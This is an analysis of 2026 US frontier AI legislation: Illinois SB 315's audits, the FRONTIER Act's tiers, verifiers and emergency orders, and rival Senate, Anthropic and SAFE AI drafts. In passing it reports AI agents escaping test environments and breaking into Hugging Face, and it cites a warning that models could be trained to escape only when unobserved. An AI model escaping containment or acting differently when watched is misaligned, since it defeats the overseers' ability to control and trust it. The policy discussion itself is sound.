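Every year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has complied with the section of the law on safety frameworks and transparency. That section includes the duty to follow the framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of internal risks sent to the state, and the ban on misleading statements. Suppose a company commits in its framework to run new cyberattack tests after every major update, but skips them once to meet a launch date. An auditor who considers this a material deviation must describe it, give the company's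 explanation and recommend any improvements.

The audit does not cover the separate sections on incident reporting and whistleblowers, so an auditor has no general duty to look for unreported incidents. A company can widen the audit by promising in its framework to report incidents promptly, but it does not have to.

The auditor judges whether the company "substantially complied", which leaves room for disagreement. A company that carried out 48 of 50 promised tests might pass if the missing two were minor, but might fail if they were the only tests for biological weapons. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. This goes somewhat beyond checking records, but it is still a compliance audit.

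The auditor must have shown that it is competent, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The report must disclose any conflicts of interest the auditors have.

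These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts, such as an auditor that owns shares in the company. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient. The law does not require developers to change auditors after a few years, and it does not expressly forbid auditors from selling them other services.

The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. To protect its secrets, the company can require auditors to read these materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Auditors who can't take notes will struggle to check one set of records against another or defend their findings later. The law refers to materials and does not expressly give auditors access to the model itself, whereas the European Commission can demand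 the weights and test the model.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. Both can request access to the report, but the company may still keep its redactions, whereas the first New York bill would have let the attorney general see an unredacted copy. The company must keep the full version for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward, so investigators could perhaps obtain it through a subpoena.

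The law sets no date for the first audit report. A company could hire an auditor late in 2028 and publish nothing until 2029.

A company that fails to have the audit done can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for a later one. The same limits apply to a company that breaks its own framework, misleads the public or fails to report an incident. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. A bad audit is not itself a violation, but it would give the attorney general a list of commitments the company had broken, so the audit requirement is more useful than the size of the fine suggests.

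A company can comply with a federal standard instead of the Illinois law if the state's emergency management agency has approved that standard as equivalent. The standard must include independent audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, so complying with a federal law without audits would not satisfy the Illinois law unless Congress overrides the state laws. New York's similar exception covers only incident reports.

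### Why the audit survived in Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0 five days later, on May 27, 2026, according to Anintent's *Illinois SB 315 frontier AI audits*, a blog post based on NBC News reports. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI* reports that trade groups criticized it over concerns about liability, the standards auditors would use, and the effect on open-source work.

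The objection about standards is the strongest. Accountants can check a company's books against detailed rules developed over many decades, and nothing comparable exists for AI safety. The law requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but those cover how to gather evidence and stay independent, not how to tell a serious test for dangerous abilities from a superficial one. The objection about open-source work seems weaker, because the audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

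Legislators amended the bill to answer some of the objections. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* describes amendments that responded to Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the state emergency management agency, and Secure AI, an advocacy group that had backed SB 53. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit should include, and how companies could protect confidential information. They also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits under the act.

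These concessions can't fully explain why the audit stayed in the Illinois bill. The audit in California's 2025 bill was also limited to compliance and would not have started until 2030, yet legislators removed it. The support of two leading developers was probably more important, because it made it harder for trade groups to argue that the industry couldn't accept an audit. By 2026, California law also required these companies to publish and follow a framework, so the Illinois audit added a check on commitments they had already made. A company that follows its framework loses little from such a check and benefits if the audit exposes rivals that don't follow theirs.

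Politics in Illinois also helped. Pritzker had promised to sign the bill, whereas Hochul had demanded changes to hers and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a broader audit requirement. When Pritzker signed SB 315, he accused many in Washington of being "captive to special interests" that profit from the absence of rules. The legislature passed the bill in May, so the July break-in at Hugging Face did not affect the votes.

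The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. SB 315 requires an audit but gives developers no such protection in return.

### Massachusetts and Michigan

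Legislators in Massachusetts and Michigan have also proposed frontier AI bills, but neither state had enacted one when Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026. Both legislatures' two-year sessions end around the turn of the year, and sponsors must reintroduce any unpassed bill in 2027.

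## The FRONTIER Act in the US House

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced, would replace most of what California, New York and Illinois require of frontier developers with federal duties. Unlike those state laws, it would have government-licensed experts judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough, and the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to stop using a model. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, with two more members from each party.

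### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also covered jobs, research and cybersecurity. Obernolte and Trahan released the draft in June, collected comments for seven weeks, and introduced a rewritten version of the part on frontier AI. The table compares the bill's July text with the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's summary of the draft.

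| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a safety framework | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| Who needs an adequacy assessment | The same developers | Only the very largest developers |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours in the same emergencies |
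| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees and contractors | No protection |
| Federal office in charge | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with $100 million a year authorized for 2027–2029 | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with no funding in the bill |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically targeting AI model development, for three years | Laws on three subjects, with no end date |

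Some of these changes weakened the bill. Daniel Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, estimates in *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) that the adequacy assessment now applies to roughly five companies. The sponsors also dropped a section that would have given dismissed whistleblowers their jobs back and twice their lost pay.

The emergency orders and the shorter deadline made other parts of the bill stricter. The sponsors were finishing the text as news spread that OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who cosponsored the bill, said in a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

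### Three cumulative tiers

Each tier carries all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Threshold | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, and regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
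| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in the past 36 months | Continuing adequacy assessment by a licensed independent verification organization (IVO), with a report at least every six months |

The government would recalculate the 36-month totals on the first day of each month. AI spending includes training, security and testing, regardless of how the company accounts for it.

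The spending test responds to Parshall's complaint about the June draft, which relied on revenue alone. Under that draft, a lab with plenty of investors and no sales could have trained frontier models without any obligations. The July bill only partly solves this. The higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a lab that spent $5 billion and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to report incidents, but it would have to produce a transparency report only when it made a model available to outsiders. Parshall expects the bill to reveal what Safe Superintelligence, a start-up worth $32 billion with almost nothing on its website, has been doing, but the public would probably learn very little as long as the company releases nothing.

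The spending test can also exclude a company that the states cover. Suppose a frontier developer has $600 million in annual revenue and spends $300 million a year on AI. It exceeds the states' $500 million revenue threshold, so it needs a safety framework in all three states and an outside audit in Illinois. It spends only $900 million on AI over 36 months, so it would need neither under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also prevent the states from enforcing their own disclosure and audit rules against it.

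A developer must add the revenue and spending of its affiliates to its own. But the House text defines an affiliate only as a company linked to another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is presumably a drafting mistake, and Congress could fix it with a few words.

### Transparency and incident reports

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an old one. The report's required contents closely follow California's law. Companies in the lowest tier could again leave dangerous abilities out of the report, since they don't need a safety framework.

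The Act's ban on false statements is narrower than California's. It covers only false statements that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, and it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A misleading safety claim in a blog post would not break this rule, though it might break consumer protection law.

The incident rule is much stronger than its state counterparts because a theft of weights or a loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The 72-hour period starts once the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred.

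The bill does not define loss of control. Parshall thinks the term covers any model that breaks out of its test environment, which would have made the July break-in at Hugging Face reportable within three days. That seems the natural reading, but a company could argue that it kept control because it could still switch the model off. Parshall wants Congress to define the term. He also warns that mandatory reports could tempt companies to train models that try to escape only when nobody is watching, because such models would produce fewer reports, as well-behaved ones would.

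Members of the public could also submit incident reports. The reports would be confidential, but state attorneys general could ask to receive them. From 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president a yearly summary without company names.

### Frameworks, audits and registration

Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year. The rules could, for example, specify how long outside biologists must test a model before its release, so a company could no longer comply by promising only "appropriate expert testing".

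However, the drafting leaves some doubt about enforcement. Section 3 of the bill lets the Under Secretary set minimum requirements, but section 4, which contains the duty to publish a framework and the penalties for breaking that duty, doesn't mention those requirements. A company might argue that it owes no fine if its framework covers all the subjects in section 4 but falls short of the Under Secretary's rules.

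The bill's yearly compliance audit closely resembles the one in Illinois, but federal auditors would have access to the company's staff and systems as well as its documents. A developer that redacts a document before publishing it would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, whereas Illinois officials receive only the redacted audit report.

Registration would follow New York's model, and the Under Secretary would publish the names of registered developers. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's.

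For most other violations, the maximum penalty is $1 million, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that published its framework 100 days late could owe up to $100 million, compared with up to $1 million in California. A state attorney general who had opted in could also sue for these penalties, but would have to pause the case if the US Attorney General sued over the same violations.

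### How a verifier gets and loses its license

To get a license from the Under Secretary, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications, and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary can grant the license only after finding every part of the plan adequate to ensure that the models the IVO assesses are acceptably safe. Expert panels on particular dangers, such as biological weapons, would advise on these decisions.

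The Under Secretary must revoke the license if the IVO loses its independence, departs seriously from its plan, or lets its methods become obsolete. The Under Secretary must also revoke it if a model the IVO verified turns out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out.

This rule gives verifiers a reason to be strict with the companies that pay them. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues in *What They're Saying*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, that the bill would create a market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". But catastrophes are rare, so a careless IVO could keep its license for years before its mistakes came to light. Meanwhile, it would face little risk from lawsuits, because the bill gives licensed IVOs immunity from most of them.

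The assessments would also start late. A very large developer has a year to hire an IVO after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take a new client, and the bill sets no deadline for that first license. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June. If the first IVO got its license at the end of 2027, a developer could wait until the end of 2028 to hire it, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029, by which time models could have changed greatly.

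### Following one finding

Suppose an IVO finds that users can easily bypass the filter that stops a company's model from helping them make a virus. The IVO sends its report, with a recommended fix, to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't persuade the IVO to soften the report before the government sees it.

- **By March 15**, 14 days after receiving the report, the company must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or will do to make the repair.
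- **By March 22**, seven days after receiving that answer, the IVO must give a signed opinion on whether the company's plan is adequate.
- **By March 31**, 30 days after receiving the report, the company must send the Under Secretary the main findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO concludes that the weak filter creates an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, without waiting for the company's answer. If the IVO learns of a new danger between regular reports, it must issue a supplemental report within seven days. The company and the IVO then have seven days each to respond. The company has 21 days from receiving the supplemental report to tell the Under Secretary what it is doing.

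The timetable does not cover what happens if the IVO decides on March 22 that the company's plan is inadequate. The bill does not forbid releasing a model that fails an assessment. It imposes fines for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government, but not for having weak safeguards. The Under Secretary could order another assessment to see whether the company made the repair, and new rules might make some repairs compulsory. Otherwise, unless the danger was imminent, the company could publish its bad result and carry on. Few companies would want to do that, but one racing a competitor might.

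### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

The IVO must judge whether the developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means safeguards that ensure the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose a model brings $5 billion a year in benefits, and the only feared catastrophe is an engineered virus that would kill 100,000 people. If the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to such an attack in a given year, the expected toll is 10 deaths. At $10 million a life, that comes to $100 million, and the model passes easily. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, or $10 billion, and the model fails. The result changes at a chance of 1 in 200, and nobody has data that could reliably show whether the chance of such an attack is above or below that.

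The definition also allows more risk from a more useful model. If the benefits in the example were $50 billion, the model would pass even with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, and even if the company had refused to install a $10 million filter that would halve the danger. Under the reasonable care standard in SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, a court could have asked why the company left out such a cheap safeguard. An IVO could still recommend the filter, but the definition doesn't make it a condition of approval.

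Another difficulty is that the bill weighs a model's total benefits against its total catastrophic risk without considering how they are distributed. Customers and shareholders receive many of the benefits, while people who have never used the model share the risk of a pandemic. The bill also leaves out harms below the catastrophic threshold, so a long series of smaller cyberattacks would not count against the model.

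Despite these problems, the test improves on a compliance audit. A fixed limit on risk would be simpler, but assessors would still have to estimate the probabilities. The Under Secretary could make the results more consistent by requiring every IVO to use the same assumptions and test how much its conclusion depends on them. The bill allows this because the licensing rules must include minimum requirements for assessments.

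### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any developer's frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could be narrow, for example barring a company from offering the model to anonymous customers until it installed a specified safeguard. It would normally also cover modified versions and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by making a close copy.

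The process starts with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The company has 10 days after receiving the order to request a hearing, where the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order expires after 45 days or seven days after the hearing decision, whichever comes first, unless the Secretary has issued a final order by then.

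A final order requires written findings and lasts 90 days, so if the Secretary issues this one on July 16, it will last until October 14. The Secretary can renew an order any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding for each renewal. The Secretary must lift an order once the danger has passed.

No court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on constitutional claims. A company could lose the use of its main product for 45 days without a judge hearing its case, and if the Secretary then let the order expire, no court would rule on whether it was justified. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but the order normally stays in force during the case.

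These limits on the courts make sense if a disaster is days away. But the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of a disaster. Read literally, the risk has to be present or impending, but the disaster can be far off. A Secretary could use that reading against a model that might help someone build a weapon years from now. A court would probably give "imminent" more weight, but the company might have to wait 45 days to make that argument.

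Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. Anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Parshall suspects Congress is trying to take back some control from the executive branch. He worries that the Commerce Department has little experience with such emergencies and that the bill doesn't explain how the department would work with the FBI or the federal cybersecurity agency. Those agencies could still investigate an attack and help defend its targets, but they would need the Commerce Department to stop the model.

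The Secretary might also learn of a danger too late. The 72-hour referral covers only companies large enough to need an IVO. Incident reports from other developers go to the Under Secretary, who has no duty to pass them on, and the Secretary has no duty to act on any warning.

### Preemption in June, July and November

The June draft would have displaced every state or local law that specifically targeted the development of AI models, but only for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), this was the most contentious part of the draft and had brought Trahan considerable criticism before the draft was released. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the draft would leave laws such as Illinois SB 315 in place, which is hard to reconcile with the draft's wording because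 SB 315 specifically targets companies that develop frontier models.

The July bill is narrower than the June draft, covering only risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it has no end date. California's framework and transparency rules could have come back into force after three years under the June draft, but the July bill would keep them displaced unless Congress changed the law.

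The July clause does not expressly cover a ban on releasing dangerous models, so New York could arguably bring back the deployment ban it repealed in March. Illinois, however, could not keep its audit. The clause would also stop California from requiring reports of loss-of-control incidents under its new bill, AB 1, but the state might still be able to give an agency the power to shut down a model. Courts might block that power if they found it interfered with the federal system. The clause's three subjects also leave out whistleblower protection, so the whistleblower sections of the California and Illinois laws would probably survive.

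The clause preempting state incident-reporting rules covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model, but the federal duty that would replace those rules applies only to frontier models. A state apparently could not require a smaller developer to report the theft of its model weights, even though no federal rule would require a report either.

The bill's preemption clause bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations". The word "new" also makes it unclear whether the clause covers existing laws. The sponsors' summary names the three existing state laws as targets, but a state could argue that obligations already in force when the bill passes are not new. Courts give more weight to the text than to a sponsor's summary, so the states would have a reasonable case.

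The timing may be the easiest problem to fix. The preemption clause would apply as soon as the bill became law, but the federal duties would start later. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the reporting system would be due by August 28, and companies would have until March 1, 2028 to publish their frameworks. In the meantime, California could not enforce its own rules. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked Congress to leave state laws in place until their federal replacements are ready.

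Parshall describes a worse possibility, in which developers have no disclosure duties under either federal or state law. NetChoice, a technology trade group that has often challenged internet laws in court, could argue that the bill's transparency duties violate free speech. If a court struck down those duties, the clause displacing state law could survive, because nothing in the bill makes it depend on them. Congress could prevent this by adding a sentence that ends preemption if the federal duties are struck down.

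On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The update would turn the federal rule into a minimum that states could exceed. Illinois could keep its audit for companies that the federal audit does not cover, and California could shorten its reporting deadline to 24 hours.

Trahan's update would also add corrective orders. If these let officials require repairs before a danger becomes imminent, the government could act against a company that fails an assessment and does nothing, without having to choose between relying on bad publicity and shutting the model down.

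### Support, criticism and prospects

Supporters mostly defend the bill as a large improvement on current law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he also saw flaws. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment thought outside evaluation would help the government understand how companies use their models internally and build expertise before the next crisis. Trahan's office published these comments, so they are not a balanced sample, but several of the people it quoted also asked for changes.

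Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill for setting a coherent federal standard for a handful of companies and leaving everyone else alone. A better argument than uniformity is that the July bill would create nationwide duties that no state imposes, including adequacy assessments and reports of harmless escapes. A federal minimum that let states set stricter rules would also create those duties.

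Opponents of a ceiling want states to stay free to respond to new dangers. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said in June that the draft traded away state protections "for nothing in return". That was an exaggeration, since the draft included adequacy assessments, and it is even less accurate for the July bill. But states moved faster than Congress on frontier AI, and a permanent ceiling would make it harder for them to do so again.

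Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* also criticizes the bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations such as a skipped safety test. Employees could use the channel open to the public, but only to report incidents. The bill would also give them no federal protection from being fired, so an engineer in a state with weak employment law would take a serious risk by coming forward.

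The bill does little to establish the office that would implement it. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a blog post, points out that the only basis for the Under Secretary's position is a single line in the definitions. The Secretary could appoint and dismiss this official without the Senate's approval. Fees from developers could pay only for registration, so Congress would have to provide other money for writing the rules, licensing IVOs and reading incident reports.

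Parshall also complains that the office would have no power to investigate, such as a right to demand documents after an incident. He contrasts this with aviation, where the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence after a crash. For very large developers, the gap is smaller than he suggests, because the Under Secretary could order an extra IVO assessment after an incident and see the full report. For every other developer, officials would depend mainly on what the company told them until the Attorney General sued.

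The bill's backers have struggled to advance it. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor, pushed for a September markup, the meeting where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. He also wanted to add language on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Trahan and another Democrat, Don Beyer, led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*). LegiScan's latest record, from September, shows no markup.

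Jung (2026) argued in June, in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, that Congress could override state AI laws only through a compromise between the parties. The July bill offered one, in which supporters of preemption accepted federal oversight and supporters of oversight accepted a ceiling on state rules. Trahan's November version keeps the oversight but drops the ceiling. This addresses the main objection from defenders of state laws, but it removes what many Republicans and companies wanted from a federal law. Trahan released the update in her own name, and Obernolte may not accept it.

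H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. If it expires, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and choose between the two versions.

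## Other federal proposals in Congress

Three more drafts of a federal frontier AI law circulated in Washington in the autumn of 2026. Senators from both parties negotiated one, Anthropic wrote another and showed it privately to lawmakers, and three House members published the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the federal government stop a dangerous model, but they differ on how hard that should be, who should check the developers, and whether states could keep their own laws.

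| | Senate draft (September) | Anthropic's draft (October) | SAFE AI Act (November outline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models; no reported threshold | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| Minimum duties | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic risks, and prove it on request | Undergo periodic outside evaluation; follow security rules | Safety framework, incident reports, more transparency |
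| Who checks | Government auditors | Private evaluators that register but need no license | Outside reviewers, under federal oversight |
| What government can stop | Release of an unsafe model; the company can go to court | Release or use of a model, if a court agrees that catastrophe is imminent | A model that poses a serious and immediate danger |
| State laws | Displaced for certain risks | Displaced for disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Kept, and states can go further |

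### The Senate draft

Three senators led the talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September, so the details come from aides and lobbyists. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported that developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks.

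The Senate proposal would require more of a company than California's SB 53 does, because an official could challenge a weak safety plan even if the company had followed it. According to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and could send government auditors to test its products. What would count as reasonable was unclear, so companies could object, as Governor Hochul did in New York, that the duty was not specific enough.

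Stan reported that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Some of those laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their staff can use classified knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would help a bomb maker, which few private evaluators could do. The laboratories' advantage is less obvious in judging whether an AI agent will escape from a test.

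Cruz described a narrower aim of addressing catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats". A law limited to those threats would not cover the break-ins that alarmed Congress over the summer. The reported power to block a model's release might not have covered them either, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

The negotiators had also not settled how much power the government would have to block a model. Companies could challenge a decision in federal court. If the government could act first, the model would normally stay off the market while the company sued. If the government had to persuade a judge first, customers could keep using the model during the case. Letting the government act first is safer when the danger is real but less fair to the company when it isn't.

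The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. One aide gave the example of someone using AI to design a nuclear or biological weapon. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead preempt state laws by type of duty, such as incident reporting. Preemption by risk could be hard to apply because SB 53 requires a single framework for all catastrophic risks. If Congress preempted state law only on weapons risks, California could presumably still enforce the parts about loss of control. If Congress covered every catastrophic risk, little of the three state laws might survive, perhaps not even the whistleblower protections that the FRONTIER Act would leave in place.

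### How the Senate talks stalled

Cruz had scheduled a committee vote before the August recess but canceled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. The pressure returned in September, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 10, Gold reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later, Gold reported that disagreements over how far it should go had resurfaced (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026).

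President Trump made the prospects worse on September 14 by saying existing law already gave the government adequate tools, which suggested he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress.

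Anthropic seems to have contributed to the delay. The three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with the company put the agreement on hold, according to Newsquawk's summary of a Punchbowl report. Anthropic wanted the bill to require developers to disclose their systems' risks publicly, which would have made it stricter, but objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to block models.

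Outside groups took incompatible positions on whether a federal law should displace state laws. On September 16, ARI (2026), short for Americans for Responsible Innovation, and more than a dozen other groups asked Senate leaders for, as a minimum, binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states could exceed. Cantwell released her own framework for catastrophic risks in early October. Responding for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law could help consumers and companies only if it displaced state laws, and called a patchwork of rules "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

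### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had asked Congress for much lighter rules in its July 2025 transparency proposal. The proposal would have required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a summary of their tests for each new model, and prohibited them from lying about whether they followed the framework. The company's 2026 draft added outside evaluators and a way for the government to stop a model.

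Politico obtained Anthropic's confidential draft of an AI safety bill and published it on October 16. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft was genuine, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The spokesperson said it represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals that Anthropic had promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June, and called the proposals "sensible policies".

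The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster that met California's casualty or damage threshold. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order, and that no other agency or official could suspend a model.

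Under Anthropic's bill, an evaluator who concludes that a model could soon help someone release a deadly virus has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department must then make its own detailed case to a judge instead of simply forwarding the evaluator's findings. The court decides every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. A judge with no training in biology could therefore have to choose between the government's experts and the company's. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, the commerce secretary could issue a provisional order first and hold a hearing afterward.

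The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. This may matter less than Calvin suggests, since the government would already have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, and a judge could hardly ignore that. In a close case, however, listing only the harms of an order could favor the developer.

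Critics also attacked the rules for evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but could certify their own competence, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require a license. The developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators under such a system to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price". That seems likely. An evaluator known for finding serious problems would lose customers, and the department could not remove a lax one for failing to meet a standard, because the draft would never let it set standards for evaluators.

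The department couldn't define what counts as a safe model either. Hashim considers this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. If tests written in 2027 became useless in 2028, only Congress could require better ones, because the draft would also displace the state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Nat Purser of AVERI, the evaluation institute that had welcomed much of the FRONTIER Act, argued that a law displacing state rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time.

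The preemption in Anthropic's draft would have gone further than the FRONTIER Act's by also preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. That would presumably rule out the emergency shutdown power in AB 1, the California bill introduced in December. Calvin said the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a frontier model than under existing law. Child safety and civil rights laws would have stayed in force.

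Hashim acknowledges that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including company security, models that escape containment, and AI that does AI research. These areas fit the incidents of 2026 well. But better containment rules would be of limited use if the evaluators checking compliance were lenient.

The best argument for the court requirement is that officials could abuse a power to stop models. An administration could use it to punish a company it disliked, and losing its main product for even a few weeks could badly damage a developer. Hashim notes that the executive branch had already targeted Anthropic. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that the company worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules against everyone. The fear is reasonable, but a law could address it without making the government wait for a full court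 case, by allowing a short emergency order that a judge must review within days.

After the backlash, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. On December 7, chief executive Dario Amodei said the team had turned the framework into legislative text after some congressional offices asked for it, but had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. Amodei had not read the text and described it as less than a formal bill. This was a retreat from October, when the company's spokesperson defended the draft as policy that Congress should adopt.

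### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on November 19. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency for frontier developers. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties.

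Jacobs objected that companies currently "write their own rules" while their models hack other companies' systems. The main criticism of SB 53 is also that developers write their own rules. A compulsory framework solves this only if someone other than the developer decides what it must contain. The announcement promises strong government oversight and rules that can adapt as the technology changes, which suggests officials would have at least some power to set standards. It gives no compute or revenue threshold and doesn't explain how the government would judge a framework.

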